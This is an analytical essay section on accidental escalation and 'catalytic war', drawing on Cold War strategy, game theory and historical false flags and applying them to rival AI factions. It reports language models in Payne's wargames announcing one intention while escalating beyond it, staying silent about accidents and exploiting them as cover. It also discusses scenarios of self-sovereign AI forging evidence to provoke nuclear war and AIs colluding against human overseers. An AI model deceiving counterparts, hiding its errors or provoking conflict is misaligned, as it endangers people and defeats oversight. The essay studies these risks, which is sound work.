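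In each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action that did not have to match it. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender, through diplomatic protests and conventional war, to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. The side that took the more severe action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. The models could see their opponent's announcements and actions from the previous five turns, and major betrayals remained visible for longer.

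The simulation could also cause an accident whenever a model announced that it was considering nuclear weapons or chose a more severe action. There was a 5, 10 or 15 percent chance, depending on the assessed risk of miscalculation, that the simulation would replace the chosen action with one that was one to three steps more severe. It told the model that the change was unintended, but the opponent saw only the harsher action.

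Accidents happened 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games. The prompts asked models to consider telling their opponents about an accident, but no model did. According to Payne, the opponents took the accidents for deliberate aggression. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote of its opponent's "consistent escalation bias" and did not consider that the move might have been an accident. Payne compares this to the fundamental attribution error, the human tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character instead of their circumstances.

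Some models also tried to profit from their own accidents, the opposite of what a contrite player would do. Gemini, playing against itself, reasoned that an accident had made it look more reckless than it was, and decided to use this to keep territory. Claude reasoned that its opponent might see an accident as part of a calculated strategy, which would give cover to a deliberate threat.

The opponents' suspicions were often reasonable, though. Claude went beyond its announced intention in 60 to 70 percent of its actions at the middle and upper levels, far more often than accidents alone could explain, so an opponent that assumed Claude meant what it did would usually have been right. The evidence about accidents also consists mainly of quotations from the models' reasoning. Payne did not run the same games without accidents, so we can't tell how much fighting the accidents caused.

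Accidents had their most dramatic effect at the top of the scale. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, but in the other two cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe action and the simulation escalated it to all-out war. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and a series of tactical strikes in the other, which it had described as controlled and strictly limited to military targets. Both games ended on that turn, before GPT-5.2 could explain or its opponent could respond.

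At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. In 28 cases where a model used nuclear weapons and the game continued, the opponent de-escalated only four times. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

GPT-5.2 usually announced modest actions and then carried them out. Without a deadline, it lost all four games against other models, which had learned that they could escalate safely. With a deadline, it won six out of eight. In one of these, it held back for 18 turns before ordering the tactical strikes that became an all-out attack, while Gemini was still predicting conventional war because of GPT-5.2's record of restraint. A faction could make the same mistake if it excuses a rival's first hostile act because the rival has a good record.

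Payne notes a similar pattern in his earlier work with Alloui-Cros, in which language models made nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Google's model exploited cooperative opponents and punished defectors, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this was disastrous for them.

### Did the rules force the models to escalate?

Critics object that the accidents could only make an action more severe. A fairer test of confusion would have included errors in both directions. Some of the reported totals also count the action that resulted from an accident instead of the one the model chose. GPT-5.2's two all-out wars were counted this way. Payne cites them at one point as evidence that the model was willing to go that far, although he stresses elsewhere that it never chose all-out war.

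The scoring also rewarded escalation. The more severe action gained territory, and territory decided the winner, so a model that made concessions would fall behind. One side's gain was always the other's loss, so there was no equivalent of the 3 points that both players get for cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma. Another rule made threats of strategic nuclear attack count for much less until either side had used a tactical nuclear weapon, which gave a model that relied on threats a reason to use a tactical weapon first.

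The scenarios also encouraged escalation. In one, the instructions to both leaders stated that whoever struck first would probably survive and that success required decisive nuclear action. In another, a leader who backed down would lose its allies. A model that escalated under these instructions may only have been playing the game well, so the 95 percent figure is poor evidence of how often a model would use nuclear weapons if the scenario rewarded peace more.

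Yet the rules did not make escalation inevitable. When GPT-5.2 played against itself in the alliance scenario, the game lasted the full 40 turns and neither side went beyond saying that nuclear weapons were under consideration, even though one was slowly losing territory. Claude and Gemini escalated to threatening cities in the same scenario, so the models' own tendencies also mattered. There were only 21 games, with only one for many combinations of players and scenario, and Payne acknowledges that not all of the findings are statistically robust.

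Models have also escalated under other rules. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that in simulations by Rivera and co-authors, peaceful actions were more common than violent ones, but some escalations were sudden and hard to predict.

News coverage blurred some of these distinctions. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported nuclear use in 95 percent of the games, but its summary of the numbers didn't explain that most of it was tactical. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* said that no model had voluntarily started an all-out nuclear war, although Gemini had chosen to do so.

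The models had no good way to prove an accident, which is the most important gap for the question of mistaken blame. They could have announced one, but an opponent would have had little reason to believe them, since deception was common and a false excuse carried no penalty. Their silence may have been sensible under these rules, so it does not show that they would hide an accident from a rival that could check their records.

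A later paper, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), points out that all of Payne's simulations were in English and cites research in which models made different value judgements when prompted in Arabic. Two factions running the same model in different languages might judge the same accident differently, though this is an inference from research on cultural values, not on crises.

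*From Apology to Action* (2026) studies repair more directly. Pairs of agents built on the same model play the prisoner's dilemma under three sets of payoffs, and the experiment tracks when they apologise, whether they then cooperate and how their opponents respond. A faction that cheated on purpose could apologise as easily as one that caused an accident. Compensation would be more convincing. With the payoffs used here, a faction gains 2 by cheating once, so if it hands over at least that much after every incident, it gains nothing by staging accidents.

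## Can a third party start a war between two others?

A single accidental error was enough to start a feud between A and B, but a third party could also cause such an error on purpose. Cold War strategists studied this danger for nuclear powers, and economists have since modelled it. Third parties have also made several attempts to cause trouble between others, though none led to a nuclear war.

### What Cold War strategists feared

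The term "catalytic war" comes from chemistry, where a catalyst sets off a reaction between other substances and remains unchanged. Strategists mainly feared that the catalyst would be a small or new nuclear power, according to the Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*.

The political scientist Arthur Lee Burns wrote the study *The Rationale of Catalytic War* in 1959, and Kobe (1962) published *A theory of catalytic war* in the Journal of Conflict Resolution. The best-known treatment is in the strategist Herman Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), which lists catalytic war as one of four ways a war could begin, along with accident, miscalculation and a calculated decision to attack.

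Kahn thought a catalytic war was more likely to start in some less devious way than through a third party's plot. A country losing a war might try to drag in a stronger one. India, for example, might do this if it were losing to China and saw an American attack on China as its only hope. Kahn pointed out that the First World War was catalytic if the term covers any attempt to draw larger powers into a conflict, since that war grew out of a quarrel between Austria and Serbia.

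Submarine-launched missiles made the original version of this scenario easier to imagine. A missile launched from land can be traced roughly to its origin, but a submarine can fire from almost anywhere and disappear. The United States began submarine patrols with Polaris nuclear missiles in 1960. In *Some Problems in the Near Future*, Kahn (1962) asked how a country should react if missiles from such submarines destroyed two of its cities. If several countries owned them, the victim presumably could not tell which one was responsible. A single obvious suspect might make matters worse, because another country could then attack at less risk to itself. Baliga and colleagues later found the same effect in their model of attribution.

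The spread of nuclear weapons would add suspects and motives. Only four countries had tested a nuclear weapon by 1962, but President Kennedy warned in 1963 that as many as 25 might have them in the 1970s. Kahn also worried that private groups might use suitcase bombs to start a war between two countries. He guessed that the international system might reach its breaking point in thirty or forty years.

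Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, thought that scenarios in which accidents or mischief cause a war leave out a step, because somebody still has to decide to fight. In Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach*, a bomb of unknown origin falls on Tel Aviv, the crisis spreads to Cairo and Washington, and the Americans decide within minutes to retaliate against Russia. Schelling thought the novel made this decision too easy, and argued that leaders would rush only if striking first brought an enormous advantage. A country whose weapons can survive a surprise attack has time to find out who was behind an explosion. Its rival knows this, and therefore has less reason to panic.

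Submarines could help a third party provoke a war or help its targets avoid one. Kahn feared them because they could hide an attacker's identity, while Schelling included submarine missiles among the weapons that would survive an attack and give leaders time to think. If A and B have submarines and the third party, C, does not, a catalytic war becomes less likely. If C also has them, A and B can still wait before retaliating, but they may learn little about who attacked.

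### Threatening escalation to bring in a protector

The political scientist Vipin Narang uses the word "catalytic" differently in *Nuclear Strategy in the Modern Era* (2014). A state with a catalytic posture keeps a small nuclear force mainly to alarm a more powerful patron into helping it. The state threatens to escalate, and the patron steps in to prevent the escalation.

South Africa is one of Narang's cases. In the 1980s its government feared an attack by Soviet-backed forces, and Cuban troops were already fighting in nearby Angola. It secretly built six nuclear bombs and planned to reveal them in stages. At first it would neither confirm nor deny having them. If a serious threat arose, it would privately tell the United States and other Western governments about them. If those governments still refused to help, it would reveal the bombs publicly, perhaps by testing one. South Africa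 never went beyond the first stage, and it had dismantled the bombs by the early 1990s.

South Africa's strategy resembles Kahn's example of India more than his submarine attack. South Africa wanted Washington to know who was making the threat and hoped American intervention would end the crisis. The provocateur in a catalytic war, by contrast, wants the fighting to start and usually has good reason to hide. The two strategies can still be equally dangerous if the patron's rival responds by entering the war on the other side.

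### A provocation that everyone can see through

A provocateur can sometimes succeed without hiding. In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (2012), Baliga and Sjöström modelled a provocation that works even though everyone knows who the provocateur is and what they want.

Two countries, here A and B, choose at the same time between a hawkish action, such as an attack, and a dovish one. For each, the hawkish action has a cost *k*, which the other cannot observe. With hypothetical figures, A's payoffs are:

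| | B attacks | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A attacks | −*k* | 2 − *k* |
| A holds back | −8 | 0 |

B's payoffs have the same form, with its own value of *k*. Each cost lies somewhere between 0 and 10, with all values equally likely. If B attacks with probability *p*, attacking instead of holding back gains A

2 − *k* + 6*p*

This increases with *p*, so A is more willing to attack if it expects B to attack. Economists call such actions strategic complements. Attacks are strategic complements in this model because A loses more when B catches it unprepared (8) than it gains by catching B unprepared (2).

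A country whose cost is below 2 always attacks, and one whose cost is above 8 never does. Any other country's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Without a third party, each side attacks if its cost is below 5, so each attacks half the time, and a quarter of the time neither does.

C is an extremist with influence or good contacts in A. C knows A's cost but not B's. It wants A to attack and would prefer B to hold back. Before A and B choose, C can stage a public provocation. In the basic model, C loses nothing by doing this and the provocation does no damage, so it can only affect what A and B expect of each other.

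If A is certain to attack, or certain not to, a provocation would only make B more aggressive, which C does not want. C therefore provokes only when A is wavering, which with these figures means that A's cost is between about 5.5 and 6.8. B knows this, so it takes a provocation as a sign that A is about to attack, and attacks too unless its own cost is above 8. B therefore attacks with 80 percent probability, which is high enough for A to attack at any cost below 6.8. Each side has predicted the other's behavior correctly.

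| | No third party | C stays quiet | C provokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often this happens when C is present | – | 87% | 13% |
| A attacks | 50% | 63% | 100% |
| B attacks | 50% | 58% | 80% |
| Both attack | 25% | 37% | 80% |
| Neither attacks | 25% | 16% | 0% |

C does harm even when it stays quiet, because B can then rule out that A is wavering. A wavering A would have kept the peace if C had not existed, and the remaining possibilities are more hawkish on average, so B has more reason to attack. Across both columns, C's presence raises the chance that both attack from 25 to 42 percent, and about three-quarters of those mutual attacks happen without a provocation. Baliga and Sjöström prove that C makes both A and B worse off, even if A is as hawkish as C would like.

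In this model, A and B cannot safely ignore C, because a country that holds back alone leaves itself open to an attack that is probably coming. This contrasts with the historian David Fromkin's 1975 argument that terrorism can always be defeated because its victims can refuse to respond as the terrorists want. An appeal for calm from A does not help much, since A would like B to hold back whether or not A intends to attack. A leader who ignores a provocation may also look weak. Baliga and Sjöström mention Jimmy Carter, who lost the 1980 presidential election partly because of his handling of the Iranian hostage crisis.

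The provocateur loses its power if aggression makes the other side back down. Suppose that A loses only 2 when B catches it unprepared but gains 8 by catching B unprepared. Attacking is then less attractive to A when B is likely to attack. A provocation that made B more hawkish would make A more dovish, which is the opposite of what C wants. In this situation, a pacifist can make A back down by making B more aggressive.

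Kellogg Insight's *A Strategy for Peace* (2012) quotes Baliga as saying that "dovish extremist action cannot work", but the paper it covers shows this only for cases where aggression provokes aggression. Real leaders may not know whether they are in such a case. During the Cold War, Americans disagreed about whether toughness would make the Soviet Union yield or fight.

C's knowledge of A also matters. If C doesn't know how A will react, a provocation may make B attack while A holds back, which is the worst outcome for C. Provoking without that knowledge is more likely to succeed when both sides are already close to attacking. Adding a second provocateur, one with inside knowledge of B, does not necessarily make war more likely. A can learn from the second provocateur's silence that B is less likely to attack than A feared, which makes A harder to provoke.

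### A provocateur that wants both sides to fight

In this model, C wants A to win, whereas in the story of the burned data centre, C wanted A and B to weaken each other. If C always wanted both sides to attack, it would provoke them every time. If everyone knew this, B could learn nothing about A from a provocation, and in theory both sides would ignore it.

C could still succeed if B had another reason to respond. Baliga and Sjöström consider a version in which B's leader gains popularity by answering a provocation with force. If that popularity is worth an extra 2 to B in the example above, and C provokes every time, B attacks 81 percent of the time and A attacks 69 percent of the time. The chance that neither attacks is only 6 percent. B learns nothing about A from the provocation, but both know that B now has more to gain by attacking.

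People may respond to a provocation even without such a reward. In *Third-party manipulation of conflict*, Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2025) tested a version of the model in a laboratory in Mexico, with small cash payments. Participants were paired, and each chose between a hawkish and a dovish action, which were given neutral labels. In some groups, a third participant who knew one player's cost first sent both players a public message naming one of the actions. This third participant was either a provocateur, who earned more if the player whose cost they knew chose the hawkish action, or a peacemaker, who earned more if both players chose the dovish one.

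Contrary to the theory, the provocateurs' messages were unrelated to what they privately knew about the player's cost, so the other players had no good reason to pay attention to them. Hawkish messages still made hawkish choices more likely, and dovish messages made them less likely. A dovish message had a similar effect whether it came from a peacemaker or a provocateur. Evdokimov and Garfagnini suggest that the messages worked by drawing both players' attention to the same action, so that each expected the other to choose it.

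The experiment therefore supports the model's conclusion but not its explanation. It is weak evidence about governments, because its participants were playing for small sums and could not investigate anything. But if a message can work just by suggesting what the other side will do, a provocateur needs less inside knowledge than the model assumes. Knowing who sent the message may also offer less protection than one would expect.

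### What happened when third parties tried

The Lavon affair of 1954 is a clear example of an attempted false flag by a third party. Britain was about to agree to withdraw its troops from the Suez Canal, and Israeli military intelligence thought the withdrawal would make Egypt more dangerous to Israel. Its agents in Egypt planted small firebombs in a post office and in American libraries. They hoped that Britain and the United States would blame Egyptian extremists, and that Britain would decide Egypt was too unstable for its troops to leave.

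Then a device caught fire in an agent's pocket outside a cinema in Alexandria. The Egyptian police arrested him and broke up the network. Britain reached its agreement with Egypt a few days later. Egypt hanged two of the agents, and the Israeli defence minister, Pinhas Lavon, resigned. Lavon denied having ordered the operation, and Israelis argued for years about who had, so principal attribution was difficult even within the government responsible.

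The agents were trying to cause a quarrel, which is easier than causing a war, and they still failed. The arrests ended the operation, but a few small fires might not have changed British policy anyway. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), John Mearsheimer uses the case to argue that it is hard to trick states into a war they would not otherwise fight. His other example is Catherine the Great, who said in 1791 that she was trying to push Austria and Prussia into French affairs so that she would be free to act. Austria and Prussia were both at war with France the next year, but Mearsheimer thinks they had their own reasons.

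In January 1917 the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, proposed an alliance to Mexico by telegram, without disguising Germany's role, and offered support for recovering Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. A war with Mexico would have kept the United States busy while Germany fought in Europe. Mexico declined, but the British had intercepted the telegram and passed it to Washington. Zimmermann admitted that it was genuine, and the United States declared war on Germany in April.

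German submarine attacks on shipping were a more important cause of that war, but the telegram helped turn American opinion. Britain, a third party that wanted the United States to join the fight, helped bring about a war between two others by revealing a genuine telegram. Better attribution would not have protected Germany, because the Americans had correctly identified the telegram's author.

The Six-Day War may be the closest thing to a successful catalytic war based on false information. In May 1967 the Soviet Union told Egypt that Israel was massing troops on its border with Syria. About three weeks before the war, Egypt's chief of staff went to Syria and found no sign of them, but President Nasser continued moving his army into the Sinai desert and then closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Israel attacked on 5 June. Historians still disagree about whether Soviet officials knew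 the report was false and whether they wanted a war. Egypt's discovery of the mistake did not prevent the war. By June, Nasser had publicly taken a stand, and Israel was responding to real Egyptian troops.

Baliga and Sjöström find their best examples in South Asia. In December 2001 militants attacked the Indian Parliament. Baliga and Sjöström say the ISI, Pakistan's military intelligence service, supported the militants, though Pakistan denied any involvement. India mobilised for war, and Pakistan moved troops from the Afghan border, where they had been pressuring militant groups, to the Indian border. On this account, the provocateurs benefited from the crisis even though no war followed.

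After gunmen attacked Mumbai in 2008, Indian officials distinguished the ISI from Pakistan's civilian government, which they believed was not involved. India did not go to war then either. Baliga and Sjöström cite the episode to show that a provocation can raise tension even when the victim does not blame the other government. But the episode also suggests this distinction can help a government avoid escalating.

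These cases do not test the model very well. It predicts provocations when leaders are wavering and none when they are very hawkish or very dovish, but someone who already knows whether a provocation occurred can usually describe the leaders in a way that fits. Causes are also hard to separate. Baliga and Sjöström say that Ariel Sharon, then Israel's opposition leader, helped spark the Second Intifada by visiting the Temple Mount in Jerusalem in September 2000. An international committee led by former US senator George Mitchell concluded in 2001 that the visit had not caused the uprising, although its provocative effect should have been foreseen.

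A provocation can also take very little effort. In 2016 a website called AWD News published an invented story that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. The Modern War Institute recounts that Pakistan's defence minister responded on Twitter by reminding Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry said the story was false, and the matter ended there. The two countries were not in a crisis, and Israel could settle the question with a denial, which would have been much less convincing if there had been an explosion.

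### Why a staged pretext is different

Two of the most famous false flags were staged to justify an invasion by the perpetrators' own country, not to start a catalytic war. On 18 September 1931, Japanese officers set off an explosion on a Japanese-owned railway near Mukden, in the Chinese region of Manchuria. They blamed Chinese soldiers, and the Japanese army used the incident as an excuse to occupy the region. On 31 August 1939, SS men posing as Poles seized a German radio station at Gleiwitz and broadcast a message in Polish. They left behind the body of a murdered man as evidence of a Polish attack. Germany invaded Poland the next morning.

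In both cases the attacker staged its own pretext, and no third party was trying to start a war between two others. Germany's leaders had already decided to invade, so learning the truth about Gleiwitz would not have changed their minds. The deception was meant for the public and other governments. Kahn made the same distinction in 1962 by discussing "arranged accidents" separately from catalytic war. He imagined a large power faking a missile launch by a small one as an excuse to disarm it.

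Mukden is less clear-cut than Gleiwitz, because the officers acted without the approval of the government in Tokyo. They also deceived their own side and drew Japan into a conflict that some of its ministers had hoped to avoid. In that respect they resemble the extremist in Baliga and Sjöström's model, who wants to make their own country more hawkish. But the officers belonged to the army that then attacked, and they did not need to frighten China into acting.

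### Why has there been no catalytic nuclear war?

No third party has ever caused a nuclear war between two others. Johnson (2021), in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, notes that many people considered the idea unworkable, but he thinks new technology has made it more plausible. The possible reasons why no such war has happened have different implications for the future.

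One possible explanation for why no third party started such a war is that few could have. Nuclear weapons spread much more slowly than Kennedy feared, and only nine countries have them today. Submarines that could fire nuclear missiles were rarer still. For most of the 1960s only the two superpowers had them, and the next to acquire them were Britain and France, both American allies. Hardly anyone could have carried out Kahn's anonymous attack. But this doesn't explain why nobody used cheaper methods, such as sabotage or forged messages, to turn an existing crisis into a war.

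Fear of discovery could explain that. A failed provocateur might have faced two angry superpowers. Suppose C values starting the war at 10 and being discovered at −1,000. C should then try only if success is more than 100 times as likely as discovery. Success would have been dangerous too. Unlike a chemical catalyst, a third party could rarely expect to remain untouched, since a nuclear war between the superpowers could have ruined countries that took no part in it.

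Leaders with time to investigate would have been more likely to discover a provocation. As Schelling argued, leaders who trust their weapons to survive an attack can wait for better evidence. But leaders did not always feel that safe, and a provocateur could choose to act when they were most afraid. The Modern War Institute notes that during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States took seriously a false report of an imminent Soviet attack but did not retaliate. This suggests that even a convincing false alarm at a very dangerous time may not be enough to start a war.

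Catalytic nuclear wars may also be absent partly because leaders have a general reluctance to use nuclear weapons. No country has used them in war since 1945, whatever the provocation. Michaels (2024), in *Politically unthinkable?*, asks why nuclear weapons get used in strategists' scenarios but not in practice, and proposes that scenarios take more account of how hard the decision is politically. A third party trying to provoke a nuclear war has to overcome the same reluctance. That reluctance would offer no protection against a catalytic war with weapons that leaders are more willing to use.

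Luck is difficult to rule out as the reason no catalytic nuclear war has occurred. About 77 years have passed since the Soviet Union became the second nuclear power in 1949. If the risk of such a war had been 4 percent a year, the chance of avoiding one for that long would have been only about 4 percent, so the risk was probably lower. But at 1 percent a year, the chance would have been 46 percent, so the record cannot show that the risk was negligible.

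The lack of known attempts is more informative. There is no well-documented case of a third party trying to start a nuclear war between two others. If investigators had been the main safeguard, or if the world had just been lucky, there should be a record of failed attempts, even though governments would have hidden some of them. Most potential provocateurs were probably unable to try, unwilling to take the risk, or uninterested in such a war.

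## How might someone provoke a war between two AI factions?

There is no known case of anyone using AI to start a war between two other parties, so most writing on the subject relies on imagined scenarios. Johnson argued in 2021 that AI gives terrorists and other outsiders an easier way to cause a nuclear disaster than building or stealing a bomb, because it could help them deceive nuclear-armed governments into using their weapons. In these scenarios, people use AI to provoke wars between states.

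### People provoking states

Johnson's summary for the Modern War Institute describes several fictional attacks. In one, a group stages a cyber operation against two rival states so that each blames the other, which Johnson calls a "double-sided catalytic attack". In another, someone floods the internet during a crisis with false reports that one side is moving its mobile missile launchers. In a third, a country uses its AI system for analysing intelligence and finds a fake video of another country's commanders planning a surprise attack against it.

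All of these attacks depend on the target reacting in haste. Johnson expects leaders in a crisis to assume the worst and check less carefully who attacked them. But he accepts that AI tools might expose a fake in time, or that the accused state might privately convince its rival that it is innocent.

In 2008 a hoax caller tried something close to the double-sided version. On 28 November, two days after the Mumbai attacks began, a man claiming to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, rang Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and threatened military action. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that Zardari's staff had put the call through without the usual checks. Pakistan's air force went on its highest alert, and jets patrolled with live ammunition. RFE/RL carried a Reuters report in which a diplomat confirmed the story. Tension eased over the next day, after the US secretary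 of state, Condoleezza Rice, rang Mukherjee and he denied making the call. The hoaxer had also tried to reach Rice, but American officials' checks stopped him.

A year later, Dawn's *Jailed militant’s hoax calls drove India, Pakistan to brink of war* named the caller as Omar Saeed Sheikh, a militant in a Pakistani prison. Unnamed investigators said he had first called Mukherjee's office, pretending to be Zardari. Indian officials tried to verify that call, and the investigators concluded that this attempt was the call from Delhi that some Pakistani officials had treated as proof of India's guilt. The Hindu's *MEA added to confusion over 2008 hoax call to Zardari* likewise suggests that India's foreign ministry accidentally made matters worse.

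Pakistan's military spokesman doubted part of this account, and Sheikh may have wanted a crisis rather than a nuclear war. But whoever made the calls needed very little equipment, because the two governments were already afraid of each other.

### When the provocateur is an AI

In *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War*, Panda (2026) argues that the third party could itself be a "self-sovereign" AI. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) define such AIs in *Self-Sovereign Agent* as systems that can pay for and extend their own operation without human involvement. Such a system would be hard to shut down because it could earn money and rent computing power anywhere.

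Small agents of this kind already exist. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes Spore.fun, a project launched in 2024 in which agents built on language models hold their own digital wallets, issue crypto tokens to fund themselves and create successor agents. The technology can seal an agent's keys so that even the person who deployed it cannot take control. According to *On the Loose*, published in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, some well-resourced people say they intend to release swarms of self-sovereign agents. Agents that can survive by selling tokens are still far from being able to set two armies against each other.

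Panda's AI might provoke a war to gain computing power or an advantage over a rival AI. If two nuclear-armed states were both trying to regulate the computers it ran on, a crisis between them could help it. To start one, it might break into sensitive systems, fabricate evidence, forge messages between governments or pay people to start violence near a disputed border. Panda adds that discovering the AI might not end the danger, since a frightened government could wrongly believe that its adversary controlled the AI, an error of principal attribution rather than causal attribution.

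Panda considers this plausible in the near term, but the argument is about what such an AI could do, and there is no record of one trying. He also thinks reasonably well-aligned agents should not deliberately cause a nuclear war.

Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, objects to the preoccupation with rogue AI, citing the Chinese ship incident, in which people were supervising the chatbot and nobody was trying to provoke anyone. The incident is a good reason to expect more trouble from ordinary mistakes than from plots, but a provocateur could exploit the same poor checking.

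### When the targets are AIs as well

Johnson and Panda both treat states as the targets. Neither extends the scenario to factions A and B, although Panda mentions rivalry between self-sovereign AIs as a motive.

Some of the methods, such as viral videos, would then matter less, because A and B have no voters to frighten. A video would affect them only if their own systems accepted it as evidence. Forged records, sensor readings and messages would matter more.

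To make A blame B, a provocateur must meet five conditions. The table applies them to three candidates: C, a state, and a group of people who hope to weaken both AIs. The entries are judgements, since no case exists to check them against.

| Condition | Third AI faction (C) | State | Human group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A motive | Strong if A and B are its main competitors | Strong if both threaten its authority, weak if it depends on either | Strong if it fears both |
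| Ability to cause harm that A notices | Likely | Likely | Limited without an insider |
| A believable link to B | Possible if it can obtain B's tools | Possible, with help from its spies | Difficult |
| No better explanation available to A | Difficult if A already suspects C | Easier if A thinks of the state as neutral | Difficult, since A would consider human sabotage anyway |
| Survival of the war | Depends on how the war goes | Doubtful if the war is fought on its territory | Doubtful if its members need the same power and networks |

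An open provocation, like the one in Baliga and Sjöström's model, can work without a false link to the rival.

The harm only has to be large enough for A to notice. Hammond and colleagues describe a test called GovSim, in which groups of language models share a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even with the best of the 15 models, the groups avoided collapse in only 54 percent of cases. In related work with simpler agents, when one began to take too much, others often responded by taking more. C might therefore start a quarrel over a shared resource just by overusing it, especially if A could not tell who had overused it first. This is an inference from games that had no provocateur, and the models in GovSim are now old.

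The fourth condition, that A has no better explanation, may be the hardest to meet. Data centres fail for many ordinary reasons, so A would normally look for a fault first. C would do best to act when A already expected an attack from B, as the hoax caller did after the Mumbai attacks.

If A learns from experience, C might not need A to explicitly accuse B. Hammond and colleagues point out that when several agents learn at once, it can be unclear whose actions caused a good or bad result. If A's losses kept coinciding with B's activity, A might gradually learn to treat B as a danger, and investigators would then find no single forged clue to disprove.

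### What it takes to deceive a machine

If A is a machine, it is not obvious what it means to deceive it. Specialists in the law of war have begun to ask the same question. In the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), White, Kwik and Velenczei imagine a convoy of unmanned vehicles that transmits the codes of a medical mission. An AI surveillance system classifies the convoy as medical, so a second system holds its fire. The convoy then releases drones that kill people.

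Perfidy means pretending to have legal protection in order to win an enemy's confidence and betray it. A 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, bans killing, injuring or capturing an enemy this way. Its definition refers to confidence and belief, and White and co-authors say that an AI system has neither, since it turns inputs into outputs by statistical inference.

They therefore propose a functional test, under which a machine has relied on a false signal if it responds to the signal as it should respond to a true one. Without such a test, they argue, the law would put the armies whose machines respected medical signals most faithfully at a disadvantage. Those armies would be the easiest to attack, and would have a reason to build machines that ignored the signals.

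C wants the opposite result, for A to attack rather than hold its fire, but the same functional test applies. C has deceived A if planted evidence makes A respond as it would to a real attack by B, whether or not A believes anything. This extends the legal argument, since framing B would not normally count as perfidy because C would be faking B's guilt rather than a protected status.

The test covers two kinds of deception. C might use false evidence that could also mislead a human investigator, such as stolen tools or forged messages. Or C might exploit patterns that A's model learned in training, using signals that mean nothing to a person. White and co-authors give the example of apparent noise that a machine classifies as a medical convoy. A person reviewing such a case might not understand why the machine reached its conclusion, but might also see no reason to attack.

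Some tricks that work on soldiers would fail on machines, which do not panic or feel pity. White and co-authors think the main weakness is that an adversary can study and exploit a rule that a system applies consistently. They are writing about rules for sparing people, but a preset rule for retaliation would have the same weakness.

Even if the deceiver is caught, its intent might remain unclear. White and co-authors expect some states to claim that a deception was an unforeseen result of a system's own learning. C might similarly blame an escaped test.

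### Would the provocateur survive?

A war between A and B could destroy the faction that provoked it. The Nautilus Institute's *Non-State Terrorism and Inadvertent Nuclear War* identifies China as the small nuclear power that worried American strategists in the 1950s. A weak third party has the most to gain if two stronger ones ruin each other, but may also be least able to withstand the damage.

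Suppose A has 45 units of computing power, B has 40 and C has 15. The table shows what C might get from three different wars.

| | A | B | C | C's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the war | 45 | 40 | 15 | 15% |
| Long, even war that spares C | 22.5 | 20 | 15 | 26% |
| Long, even war that also halves C | 22.5 | 20 | 7.5 | 15% |
| Quick victory for A | 60.5 | 0 | 15 | 20% |

In the last case, A loses a tenth of its own computers and captures half of B's. C's share goes up, but C now faces a single rival four times its size, and A no longer has B to worry about. So C needs a long and fairly even war that stays away from C's own equipment. C might be able to start a war, but it would have much less control over its course.

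The risk of being caught in a war between A and B should deter a cautious faction C, unless it expects to lose anyway. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) uses game theory to explain why groups facing a common threat gain by uniting and why the threat gains by dividing them. The paper is about people threatened by AI, but if the same logic holds among AI factions, C might provoke A and B because it feared they were about to unite against it. C could then find the risk acceptable.

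A state's skilled intelligence services might steal B's tools, as Turla stole Iranian ones. But its officials might reveal the operation, as Israelis did after the Lavon affair, and its citizens would suffer if A and B fought over the local power supply. A state strong enough to provoke A and B might also have safer ways to restrain them, such as cutting off their electricity or their supply of chips, so provocation makes most sense for a state that has lost those options.

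### People who want to weaken both AIs

A human group might hope to save itself by turning two dangerous AIs against each other. Some people have proposed a milder version, in which humans reward rival AIs for informing on one another. *A Common Sense Argument for Mutually Misaligned AGIs* replies that the AIs would probably recognize the scheme and join forces against the humans behind it.

It tells a story about a tribe whose land two industrial nations want to colonise. The nations hate each other more than they dislike the tribe, so a member of the tribe secretly offers each of them help against the other. But the nations' representatives meet each other far more often than they meet the tribe. Each uses hints about the tribe's offer in its dealings with the other, until both know what the tribe is doing. One nation then offers the other a better deal than the tribe could, and they reach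 an agreement at the tribe's expense without ever coming to trust each other. The tribe loses because it is absent from most of the negotiations.

*What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, takes a similar view. It compares the plan to a few children trying to govern a city of sociopaths by keeping them divided. It adds that the AIs would have the most reason to collude just when the plan seemed about to put humans permanently in charge.

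Both arguments are right about a real weakness of human provocateurs, but they depend on the AIs being able to negotiate easily and keep their bargains. The evidence from colonial history is also mixed. Britain and France fought each other in North America in the 1750s, with Native American allies on both sides. Two AI factions that already had many disputes might go to war even if they understood what the humans wanted.

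Dawn's exposure of the hoax call in 2008 did not unite India and Pakistan. Mukherjee accused Pakistan of leaking the story, according to The Financial Express' *India blasts Pakistan over hoax Mumbai call* (2008). At that point the two governments did not agree on where the call had come from. A and B could unite against a provocateur only if both accepted the same account of what had happened, but A might suspect that B had invented the provocateur to excuse itself.

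### The plea of having been framed

Factions that expect provocations may learn to discount evidence against each other. This would make it harder for C to provoke a war, but it would also help a guilty B, which could claim that C had framed it.

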